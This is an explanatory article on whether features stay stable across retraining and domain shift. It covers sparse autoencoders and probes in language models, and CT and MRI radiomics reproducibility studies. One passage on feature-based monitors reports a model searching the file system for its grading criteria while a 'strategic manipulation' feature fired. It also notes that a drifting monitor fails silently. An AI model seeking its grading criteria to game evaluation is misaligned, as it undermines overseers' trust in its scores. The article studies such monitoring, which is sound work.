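# Do Model Features Stay Stable Across Retraining, New Data and Domain Shift?

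## What is a model feature, and what can change it?

A feature is a pattern in an AI model's internal numbers that stands for one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script or legal language. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, use features as their basic unit of description. They name features, count them, and turn them up or down to see how the model's output changes. A few companies also automatically check chosen features for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. All of this work relies on the assumption that a feature will still be there the next time someone looks. Whether it is there depends on how researchers find features and what has changed since they last looked.

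### From neurons to directions

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each of its layers computes a fixed-length list of numbers for each token, called an activation.

The smallest unit in a layer is the neuron, which contributes a single number. Trying to understand a model by working out what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, so a high value doesn't show which of these the model is reading.

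*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gave superposition as one likely cause. In superposition, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations rarely interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most text. If we treat the activation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, each combination is a direction in that space. In the technical sense, a feature is such a direction together with a number for how strongly it is present in a given activation. The feature fires when that number is above zero.

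Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description people add afterwards. Evidence about stability is relevant to that question because two convenient descriptions of the same model could differ without either being wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

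Recovering features from an activation means solving for more unknowns than there are measurements. For example, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a case with 32,768 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model whose activations each contain 4,096 numbers. The problem can be solved only if very few features are present at any one time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that relies on this. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number per feature, and sets most of those numbers to zero:

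$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the few numbers that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of weights that the SAE learns, the two $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is the step that forces most of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

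$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the token "U.S." in the court citation "347 U.S. 483", an SAE might assign 9.2 to a feature for legal citations, 3.5 to one for abbreviations, smaller values to a few dozen others, and zero to the remaining 32,000 or so (these values are invented). The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds the results. The sum should be close to the original 4,096 numbers.

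SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most feature values at zero. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so some activations can use more than $k$ features and others fewer.

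Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted TopK for language models partly because the L1 penalty pulls every feature value towards zero, including correct ones. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened TopK's fixed limit on the number of features used per activation. Their SAE used a single feature on some activations and more than 80 on others.

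A dictionary never rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, and even a very large one leaves out a good deal of what the model computes. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning. A person or another language model describes a feature afterwards, based on the text on which it fires. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which affects which features turn up. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters, in a dictionary of 512 features, but three that split the same kind of text among them in a dictionary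 of 4,096. "The legal citation feature" is therefore shorthand for a feature in one particular dictionary.

### Linear probes

A linear probe instead starts with a concept someone has already chosen. To build one, a researcher picks a layer, records the model's activations on labelled examples, and trains an ordinary linear classifier to predict the label, as Tsatsos (2026) describes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The classifier learns a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and its score for a new activation $x$ is $w \cdot x + b$. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Alarming words occur in both groups, as in the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?"

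Like an SAE feature, a probe picks out a direction in activation space. Researchers train a probe on examples labelled for a chosen concept and get one direction, which also reflects any accidental regularities in those examples. Training an SAE requires no labels and produces thousands of directions, but the concept they want may not be among them.

A probe can also take SAE feature values as its input instead of the raw activation, as both Goodfire and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describe. Such a probe depends on the SAE's dictionary, so anyone who replaces the dictionary has to retrain the probe.

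### Five kinds of change

A developer first trains a base model to predict text from a very large collection, then trains it further into a chat model that follows instructions. The developer can also train the base model on text written by a stronger model, which is called distillation. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint is strictly a different model. The four base models in Tsatsos's study each had at least two such successors within months.

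Because models, dictionaries and inputs can all change, the word "stability" covers at least five situations.

| What changes | Model | Dictionary | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary's seed | same | retrained on the same data | same |
| The dictionary's training data | same | retrained on other data | same |
| Further training of the model | trained further | kept, adapted or retrained | same |
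| The model, from scratch | new | new | same |
| The inputs | same | same | different |

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a base model, using ordinary web text, and finds that feature 8,112 fires on citations such as "347 U.S. 483". The researcher labels it "legal citation".

Training an SAE begins from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. The researcher now retrains the SAE with a new seed and changes nothing else. Feature 8,112 will probably be something else in the new dictionary, since the order of features is arbitrary. "Legal citation" is stable if any direction in the new dictionary points nearly the same way as the original. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, call agreement between such runs run-to-run consistency, and point out that people who share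 a dictionary and its descriptions across projects rely on this consistency.

A feature found in one training run may not reappear in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. One feature from the first run fired on the abbreviated country name in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 for distinguishing text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't, so the feature was not just noise. Its counterpart in the second run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That counterpart fired on stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

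Changing the dictionary's training data is a harsher test. If the researcher swaps web pages for court opinions, the single citation feature may split into separate features for Supreme Court cases, statutes and footnotes. If the new data are all computer code, there may be no citation feature at all. A feature is stable in this sense if its direction and the citations it fires on stay the same when the training text changes. A missing feature would reflect the change in training text, since the model's activations on "347 U.S. 483" would be the same as before. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compared training on web text with training on text the model itself had generated. Dictionaries trained on data unfamiliar to the model were more sensitive to the seed and less robust across datasets, so the results of a seed experiment depend partly on the training data.

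Further training of the model changes the activations themselves. When a base model becomes a chat model, a researcher can run the new activations through the old dictionary. "Legal citation" is then stable if it fires on the same citations about as strongly as before. The researcher can also train a new dictionary and look for the old direction in it. A third option is to fine-tune the old dictionary on the new activations, as *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) did with an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o and then fine-tuned on activations from the chat version.

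Even if a feature still fires on the same inputs, later layers may come to use it differently. Turning up "legal citation" might make the base model produce case names and the chat model add a disclaimer about legal advice. In the April 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the effects of individual features on the model's behaviour often changed over post-training, which is all the training after the base stage.

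A model retrained from scratch with a different seed shares no coordinates with the original, even if the design and data are the same. The seventeenth number in one model's activation has no relation to the seventeenth in the other's, so comparing directions between them is meaningless. The researcher has to run both models over the same text and check whether the second has a feature that fires on the same citations.

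Bricken and colleagues did this with a pair of one-layer models. The median feature in the first had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons (1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly). This is fair evidence that features are more than an accident of one network. But the models were tiny, and because the team retrained the dictionaries along with the models, the correlation could be below 1 because of either the models or the dictionaries.

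New inputs involve no retraining, so the direction of "legal citation" cannot change, but its firing can indicate something different. For example, the researcher, who has tested the feature only on American text, might give the model German judgments, where citations take another form, and then lists of machine part numbers, which look somewhat like American citations. The feature is stable across this domain shift if it fires on the German citations and stays at zero on the part numbers.

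In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. One is that no feature fires only when another feature is active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data but violated them increasingly as the test data became less similar to it, even though their feature directions stayed fixed.

### Monitors that rely on fixed features

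These distinctions have practical consequences because people use features to build monitors as well as to study models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the usual practice at Anthropic: researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, identify the features that fired, and can then use those features as probes on other transcripts.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). During post-training, it sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a listed feature reached the top one per cent of its values on a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. The model was still changing during this monitoring,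 and the system card that reports it also describes features whose effects shifted over the same period.

For other monitors, the first change is in the inputs. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses a classifier on top of a frozen SAE encoder to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire trained the classifier on synthetic messages to protect privacy, but it had to work on real ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

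Reuse is attractive because, as Tsatsos points out, a new probe for every successor model means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting again. But a monitor that has stopped working still produces scores. If "legal citation" fires half as strongly in an updated model, fewer of its values reach the threshold, and the operator sees only a drop in alarms.

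## How often do radiomic features fail to reproduce?

Medical imaging researchers were dealing with unstable features years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In radiomics, they compute hundreds or thousands of numbers from a medical scan, such as a tumour's volume or the coarseness of its texture, and use them to predict how aggressive the tumour is or how the patient will respond to treatment. Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, found about 19,000 records on radiomics in a medical database, but almost no hand-designed radiomic tools in routine use. They blame poor reproducibility and weak validation more than the algorithms.

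A radiomic feature is calculated from an image with a fixed formula, so training can't produce a different set of features. Only the image changes. The nearest equivalent for a language model is applying the same feature dictionary to new inputs. This should be an easier case than retraining, because nobody has to match new features to old ones.

Most radiomic features come out nearly the same when a patient is rescanned in the same scanner a few minutes later, but many fail to reproduce when the scanner or its settings change. The share that reproduce after such changes has ranged from none to more than 80%, depending partly on the equipment and partly on how researchers score agreement.

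### From scan to number

*Artificial intelligence-driven radiomics study in cancer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides a radiomics study into six steps: acquiring the image, preprocessing it, outlining the region of interest, computing features, selecting the useful ones, and building a predictive model.

Measuring the radiomic features of a lung tumour, for example, starts with a CT scan. The scanner sends X-rays through the chest from many angles, and reconstruction software turns the measurements into a stack of slices. Each slice consists of small boxes called voxels, and each voxel has a density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. The operator chooses the tube current (more current means less noise), the slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. A radiologist or a program then outlines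 the tumour. Feature software sorts the densities into bins, often 25 HU wide, and calculates the features from the voxels inside the outline.

Shape features, such as volume and longest diameter, depend only on the outline. First-order features, such as the average or the 90th percentile, describe the densities without regard to where each voxel sits. Texture features describe how neighbouring voxels relate to each other. One of these, called contrast, uses the share $p(i,j)$ of neighbouring pairs in which one voxel falls in bin $i$ and the other in bin $j$:

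$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, p(i,j)$$

A perfectly even region scores 0, and a region where every neighbouring pair differs by two bins scores 4.

Researchers usually also apply the same formulas to filtered copies of the image, each of which brings out detail of a certain size or direction. In *Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features*, Jha, Mithun and colleagues (2021) applied 90 formulas to the original image and 11 filtered copies, which gave them 1,080 features.

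*Radiomics feature reproducibility under inter-rater variability in segmentations of CT images* (Haarburger, Müller-Franzes and colleagues, 2020) lists four sources of unwanted variation: the scanner and its settings, the reconstruction algorithm, the feature software, and the segmentation outline. An international initiative has since standardised the feature formulas, but this does not remove differences in the images.

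*A Stability Atlas for IBSI Radiomics Features Using Synthetic Digital Phantoms* (Yamamoto, 2026) uses a simulation to illustrate how large those differences can be. Yamamoto generated an artificial texture with a contrast of 0.26, then degraded the image in ways a scanner might. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10, 25 and 50 HU-like units raised the contrast to 0.60, 2.28 and 8.27, while heavy blurring lowered it to 0.16. The highest value was about 50 times the lowest, although the underlying texture was the same throughout.

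### Repeatability, reproducibility and the ICC

Jha and colleagues distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. A feature is repeatable if it keeps its value when the same subject is scanned again with the same equipment and settings. It is reproducible if it keeps its value when the scanner, settings, software or operator changes. Researchers often test both on a phantom, an object of known material that stands in for a patient and can be scanned repeatedly without harm.

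The usual score is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between subjects:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scanner}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose a feature has a variance of 9 between patients, and each scan adds random error with a variance of 1. The ICC for repeat scans on one machine is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If the hospital uses several scanners, and differences between them add a variance of 8, the ICC drops to 9/(9 + 8 + 1) = 0.50.

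The ICC can also fall without any change in the equipment. If the original single scanner is used on patients who resemble each other more, so that the variance between them is 2, the ICC is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. The error is the same as before, but the real variation between patients is smaller. An ICC therefore describes a feature in a particular group of subjects and may not hold in another.

The formula above measures absolute agreement, so the ICC falls if one scanner adds the same amount to every patient's value, even though the patients stay in the same order. Some researchers don't count this constant offset as a fault and use another version of the ICC, called consistency, which ignores it. In the example, this would bring the 0.50 back up to 0.90. For one texture feature in Yamamoto's simulation, the agreement ICC was 0.54 and the consistency ICC was 0.98. Consistency is enough for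 ranking patients who all went through one scanner, but comparing the feature with a fixed cut-off requires agreement.

Some studies instead use the concordance correlation coefficient, which compares pairs of readings and also penalises constant offsets. Many researchers require a value above 0.90 on either measure. Haarburger and colleagues point out, however, that researchers have never agreed on a cut-off and that some accept 0.75.

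### The same scanner and different scanners

Jha and colleagues measured repeatability using public scans of 32 people with lung cancer, each scanned twice about 15 minutes apart. Of the 1,080 features, 82% had an ICC of at least 0.90, and only 3% scored 0.75 or lower.

To test reproducibility, they scanned a phantom on two Philips scanners and one GE scanner, using six combinations of tube current and slice thickness on each. When they compared the six combinations within a scanner, 30% of the features scored 0.90 or higher. When they compared scanners using the same combination, 14% did, and 67% scored 0.75 or lower.

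Jha and colleagues used the consistency version of the ICC, which raises the 14% figure by ignoring any shift a scanner applies equally to every value. But their choice of phantom lowers the figure, because the measurements came from a single uniform sphere filled with water, with very little real variation to detect. Even when they rescanned the phantom on the same machine without moving it, only 45% of the features passed, compared with 82% in patients. A motionless sphere should be easier to measure twice than a breathing person, so the low figure probably reflects the lack of variety in the phantom more than imprecision in the scanners.

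In scans of 104 of the team's own lung-cancer patients, made with three protocols on one scanner, 19% of the features reached 0.90. When the team compared 2 mm with 5 mm slices, 47% reached it. Only 14% did between scans with and without contrast medium, a dye that makes blood vessels stand out, though the tube current also differed. Some of that loss isn't really a failure, because the dye changes the density of the tissue and a good density feature should reflect that.

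Across all the experiments, 138 features (13%) were both repeatable and reproducible. Tumour volume was more stable than any of them, with a median ICC of 0.99. About a fifth of the 138 correlated so closely with volume that they added little information beyond it.

Two later phantom studies used more varied objects. In *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) filled a box with 28 materials, including several kinds of wood, rice, sand and cat litter, and scanned it on five CT systems from four manufacturers at three radiation doses. In *Phantom-based evaluation of radiomics feature stability for low-dose CT lung cancer screening*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a life-size chest model with eight artificial nodules and scanned it on five machines from three manufacturers. Both teams used the stricter agreement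 version of the ICC to compare settings and scanners.

| Study | Features | Required ICC | Same scanner and settings | Same scanner, other settings | Different scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 1,080 | 0.90 | 82% in patients, 45% in phantom | 30% | 14% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 93 | 0.90 | 97% (by a different test) | 86% | 0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2,022 | 0.95 | not measured | 38–53% | 16% |

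In all three studies, more features failed to reproduce when the scanner changed than when only the settings on one scanner changed. The percentages within a column are not directly comparable because the studies scanned different objects, used different settings and required different values for a feature to count as reproducible. For example, Zheng and colleagues varied only X-ray tube voltage and current, not slice thickness.

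The zero in Zhu and colleagues' results is hard to take at face value. The 93 features include simple ones such as average density, and the materials ranged from air to salt. The average densities that two working CT scanners measure for the same material should differ by far less than the densities of air and salt do, which would produce a high ICC. The way the team grouped the materials when computing the ICC may explain part of the result. Their within-scanner results are less surprising, and show that a feature can stay stable across a fourfold change in dose and still differ between scanners.

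### Why settings can matter more than the manufacturer

"Different scanners" can range from two near-identical machines in one hospital to machines that share hardly any settings. *The application of a workflow integrating the variable reproducibility and harmonizability* (Ibrahim, Refaee and colleagues, 2021) studied this range using 13 public scans of one phantom, made on GE, Philips and Siemens machines. The phantom has ten layers of different texture, and the team marked out 16 cubes in each. For each of the 78 possible pairs of scans, they counted how many of 91 features had a concordance above 0.90.

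The count ranged from 8 features (8.8%) to 78 (85.7%). The best pair of scans came from the same model of Philips scanner, with settings that differed only in X-ray exposure, by 15%. The worst pairs compared a GE scan with 0.49 mm pixels to Philips scans with pixels about twice as wide, a different kernel and slightly thicker slices.

Among the pairs in between, 71 features agreed between two GE models with identical settings except for exposure. Only 13 agreed between another two GE models, which differed in pixel size as well as exposure. Seventy-four agreed between a GE scanner and a Philips scanner with the same pixel size and otherwise similar settings. The manufacturer was evidently a poor guide to whether features would reproduce. Unlike Jha and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues did not resample the images to a common voxel size before computing the features, so the differences in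 pixel size probably reduced agreement more.

Only eight features passed in all 78 pairs:

- the 10th and 90th percentiles
- the minimum and maximum
- the mean and median
- the root mean square and the total energy, which both add up squared densities.

All eight are first-order features, so they ignore how voxels are arranged. Blur and noise change the relation between neighbouring voxels much more than they change an average over thousands of voxels. The phantom also raised these features' scores, because its layers range from −900 HU, close to air, to +700 HU, as dense as bone. Tumours differ from each other far less, and the ICC falls when the measured objects are more alike, so the same scanners would produce a lower ICC for the average density of tumours.

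Features from real patients' scans are similarly sensitive to settings. Pozzi and colleagues describe a study of liver metastases in which researchers reconstructed each patient's scan with different doses, slice thicknesses and kernels. Only 11% of the features were reproducible, and slice thickness had the largest effect of any single setting. *Influence of scan mode, tilt, and radiation dose on CT radiomic metrics* (2026) reports that 13 of 93 features in a phantom were robust to changes that included tilting the scanner.

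### Brain scans at three sites

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has the further problem that voxel brightness has no fixed unit and depends on the machine and the scanning sequence, whereas CT voxel values are on a physical scale.

In *Investigation of the Inter- and Intrascanner Reproducibility and Repeatability of Radiomics Features*, Mitchell-Hay, Ahearn and colleagues (2022) analysed brain scans of 14 people who each visited three centres twice within two weeks. All three centres had GE scanners of the same field strength and kept their settings as similar as they could. The team computed 1,595 features on the whole brain. Across the centres, 40 features (3%) had an ICC above 0.90, while 1,328 (83%) had an ICC below 0.50. The features with the highest ICCs were mostly measures of size, such as brain volume, and others that tend to grow with size, such as total energy.

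Reproducibility was also poor across repeat visits to the same centre. Between 12 and 57 features passed at each centre. Only eight passed at all three, and none of those was among the 40 that agreed across centres. This test was stricter than the one Jha and colleagues used, because a feature needed both a concordance above 0.90 and a wide range of values across people.

These are the worst results of any patient or volunteer study here, and the choice of subjects probably contributed. The participants were 14 adults with no diagnosed neurological disorder, whose brains look much more alike than 14 tumours do. With so little real variation between people, even a modest scanner effect can push the ICC below 0.50. The study still gives good reason to distrust texture features from MRI when the data come from several hospitals, but it doesn't show how well the same features would separate patients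 with brain tumours from patients without.

More recent work on other parts of the body also found few stable features. *Assessment of Robustness of MRI Radiomic Features in the Abdomen* (2025) tested faster scanning and deep learning reconstruction, and found that only 6.5% to 9.7% of features kept an ICC above 0.90, depending on the type of image. In PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, *Impact of dose reduction and multi-parametric harmonization on multi-organ radiomics robustness* (2026) reports that only 35 of 107 features reached the lower threshold of 0.75 in at least one region of the body.

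Reproducibility also depends on the object being scanned. In *Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors*, Duong, Lee and colleagues (2026) scanned 3D-printed objects at four institutions, ten times on each MRI scanner. Features of rigid grids varied less from scan to scan than features of hollow egg shapes filled with vitamin capsules and olive oil.

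### When readers draw different outlines

Two radiologists rarely draw the same outline around a tumour. To find out how much this affects radiomic features, Haarburger and colleagues kept each image the same and changed only the outline. They used a public collection of lung CT scans in which four experts had each outlined the lesions. To get more outlines, they also trained a neural network to produce plausible ones and generated 25 for each lesion. They did the same for kidney and liver tumours, and computed 92 features for every outline.

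The experts' outlines overlapped well, with a median score of 0.87, where 1 means identical. Across the experts' outlines, 88% of the features had an ICC above 0.80, compared with 84% across the network's outlines of the same kind of lesion. Features that were unstable across the experts' outlines tended to be unstable across the network's too (the two sets of ICCs had a correlation of 0.92).

Shape features were the most stable, with a mean ICC of 0.93 across the three organs. The texture family that includes contrast averaged 0.92, first-order features averaged 0.91, and the remaining texture families scored lower. Shape features depend only on the tumour's outline, but they changed relatively little when the outline did because tumours vary so much in size. A disagreement of a millimetre or two at the edge is small next to the difference between a 5 mm nodule and a 50 mm mass. The longest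 diameter on a single slice, which is probably the measurement doctors use most, scored 0.91 among the experts, lower than most other shape features.

These figures look much better than those for changes of scanner, although the required value of 0.80 is also lower. Pozzi and colleagues cite a systematic review of 481 studies that also found that image acquisition causes more variation than outlining, particularly in MRI. The results for kidney and liver are weaker evidence than those for lung, because the kidney and liver collections contain only one expert outline per tumour. The network therefore had no examples of experts disagreeing about the same tumour, and nobody could check whether its 25 versions resemble what 25 radiologists would draw.

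### Why some studies find no scanner effect

*Reproducibility of radiomic features in CT images of NSCLC patients* (Rinaldi, De Angelis and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict much of this. Rinaldi and colleagues computed 1,414 features for 103 patients with lung cancer and concluded that neither the scanner nor the tube voltage affected the features significantly. In their fullest analysis, one feature depended on the scanner and five on the voltage.

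Both scanners came from GE, and the hospital ran them with the same slice thickness and kernel. Ibrahim and colleagues also found good agreement between GE models with matching settings, so the studies are compatible on this point.

The design matters even more. Each patient went through only one of the scanners, 50 on the first and 53 on the second, so Rinaldi and colleagues could only compare different groups of patients, and differences between patients hide differences between scanners. In the earlier example, with a patient variance of 9 and an error variance of 1, the difference between the two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.6. If the second scanner added 1 to every value, that shift would be about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant, and testing 1,414 features at once raises the threshold for significance further. If the same 50 patients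 had gone through both scanners, the differences between patients would cancel out. The standard error would be 0.2, and the same shift would be five standard errors.

Comparing groups can still detect a large offset between scanners. The scanner variance of 8 that lowered the ICC to 0.50 in the example corresponds to two scanners that differ by 4, or more than six standard errors, and Rinaldi and colleagues would have detected that. But if a scanner raises some patients' values and lowers others', the averages may not change at all, however unreliable the individual values become.

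In another comparison in the same paper, the team avoided this problem by reconstructing each patient's raw data six times, with different amounts of a noise-reducing algorithm, so that every patient served as their own control. Of the 1,414 features, 1,042 shifted systematically, but for most of them the shift was small compared with the differences between patients. The concordance of 154 features fell below the team's cut-off of 0.85.

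Other reports of "no significant difference" have similar weaknesses. Sharma, Al-Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility of MRI Radiomics Measurements in Men with Prostate Cancer*, compared prostate scans made about a year apart. Thirty-seven men had both scans on the same type of machine, and ten had them on different types. On one kind of image, 78% of lesion features reached an ICC of 0.50 in the same-machine group and 56% did in the other. The team found no statistically significant difference between the groups overall and took this as a sign of robustness. But with only ten men in one group, the study had little chance of detecting a difference. On another kind of image, only 18% of lesion features reached 0.50 in each group, so the features were about equally unreliable whether or not the machine changed. A year is also long enough for a prostate to change, even in men whose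 cancer is stable.

Tu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating consistency of radiomic features derived from CT images*, took a small foam phantom containing a vial of water to six cancer centres in British Columbia and scanned it on eight GE machines. They found ICCs above 0.94 and no significant differences between centres. But they used only one phantom, so the "real differences" in the ICC ratio seem to have been differences between the features themselves, whose typical values ranged from about 0.1 to the order of a million, far enough apart for any scanner to distinguish. When the team looked at each feature separately, 52.5% had a standard deviation across scanners of no more than 10% of their mean, and for a third it was more than 20%.

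*Comprehensive Investigation on Controlling for CT Imaging Variabilities in Radiomics Studies*, by Ger, Zhou and colleagues (2018), provides the most useful evidence that scanner differences can be tolerable. They collected scans of a six-material phantom from 100 CT scanners at 35 clinics, using each clinic's own chest and head protocols as well as one shared protocol. They compared the variation between scanners with the variation between patients, 20 with lung cancer and 30 with head and neck cancer.

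Ger and colleagues counted a feature as acceptable if the standard deviation due to imaging was at most a third of the standard deviation between patients, after adjusting for differences in the average. At that limit, the variance due to imaging is a ninth of the variance between patients, as in the first worked example, and the ICC is 0.90. For the lung patients, 39 of 46 features met this standard with the clinics' own chest protocols and the simplest preprocessing, and 41 met it with the shared protocol.

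That is about 85% of features or more, compared with the 14% that Jha and colleagues found between three scanners. Ger and colleagues made the test easier in some respects. They used no wavelet features, dropped three features that were sensitive to exactly where in the phantom they measured, and accounted for slice thickness separately, which kept one of the most damaging settings out of the total. But they also compared scanner variation with the variation among actual patients, whereas Jha and colleagues had only a sphere of water for comparison. The comparison with patients is the relevant one for judging whether a feature can tell patients apart, though its result depends on who the patients are. If a trial enrolled only people with small, similar tumours, fewer of the 46 features would meet the standard on the same 100 scanners.

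## What did radiomics do about unstable features, and what carries over to AI models?

Radiomics researchers have tried three main remedies for unstable features: agreeing on exact formulas for common features, keeping only the features that reproduce, and statistically adjusting feature values to make scanners comparable. The agreed formulas nearly eliminated differences between the results of different computer programs, but they don't correct for differences between scanners. The other two remedies can reduce scanner effects. However, selecting stable features can leave only features that measure little more than tumour volume, and statistical adjustment can remove real differences between patients.

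### Agreeing on the formulas

Two programs can give different values for the same feature of the same image. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* (2020) gives the example of brightness normalisation, which some programs base on the tumour alone and others on the whole image. Programs can also use the same name for different formulas. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is 3 for a bell curve, but some programs subtract 3 and report 0.

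The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international collaboration, set out to remove such differences. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020) describes how 25 teams, each with its own software, computed the same features from the same data until their results agreed. They started with an artificial image of 80 voxels, small enough for the organisers to work out most of the correct values by hand. Fifteen teams then used a CT scan of a lung cancer patient, which also required them to agree on how to resample voxels and sort densities into bins.

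Every four weeks or so, the organisers compared the submissions and took the most common value of each feature as a provisional reference. The teams then corrected their software or asked for a clearer definition. At the first comparison on the artificial image, fewer than three teams matched the reference for 77% of the features. By March 2019, that share had fallen to 0.4% on the artificial image and from 65% to 1.4% on the CT scan. The teams eventually agreed on definitions and reference values for 169 of 174 features. Four of the five remaining features involve fitting the tightest possible box or ellipsoid around a tumour, which requires a complex algorithm that the teams could not standardise.

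Nine teams then computed the features on new scans of 51 sarcoma patients. On CT, the teams' values agreed closely for 166 features, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the ICC above 0.90. The organisers had first removed any feature for which a team's software didn't match the reference values, so the result doesn't apply to radiomics software in general. But it does show that programs matching the reference values on one scan also agree on others.

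However, all the teams worked from the same images and outlines, and Zwanenburg and colleagues warn that standardised features may still not be reproducible across scanners. The phantom results of Ibrahim and colleagues support this warning, because they all came from a single program that largely follows the IBSI definitions.

The original standard also left out image filters, which generate most of the features in many studies. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* (Aguirre-Meneses, Stoehr-Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 extension covers common filters, but that complex texture features still vary between programs.

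### Keeping only the features that reproduce

The simplest remedy for scanner effects is to measure each feature's reproducibility and discard the features that fail. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas* (Gitto, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 studies and found that only 18 (37%) checked reproducibility. Sixteen of those compared repeated outlines of the tumour, which requires no new scans. Only two tested the effect of image acquisition or processing, although acquisition is usually the larger source of variation. The minimum intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for keeping a feature ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

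Even careful selection can keep features that are reproducible but not useful. A patient's chest width, for example, is easy to measure on any scanner and varies a good deal between people, but it probably has little to do with whether a tumour will respond to treatment. *Making Radiomics More Reproducible across Scanner and Imaging Protocol Variations* (Mali, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) adds that selection can also throw away informative features.

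The best-known case of selection going wrong is a signature, or set of features, published in 2014 to predict how long cancer patients would survive. Putz and Fietkau (2021) recount its history in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*. Its developers started with 440 features in four categories: intensity, shape, texture and filtered versions. From each category they chose one feature that was stable across repeat scans and outlines and also predicted survival. The signature worked in three outside groups of patients, with a concordance index of 0.65 to 0.69. This index is the chance that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner, so guessing would score 0.5. Other teams later confirmed the signature in three more groups of patients.

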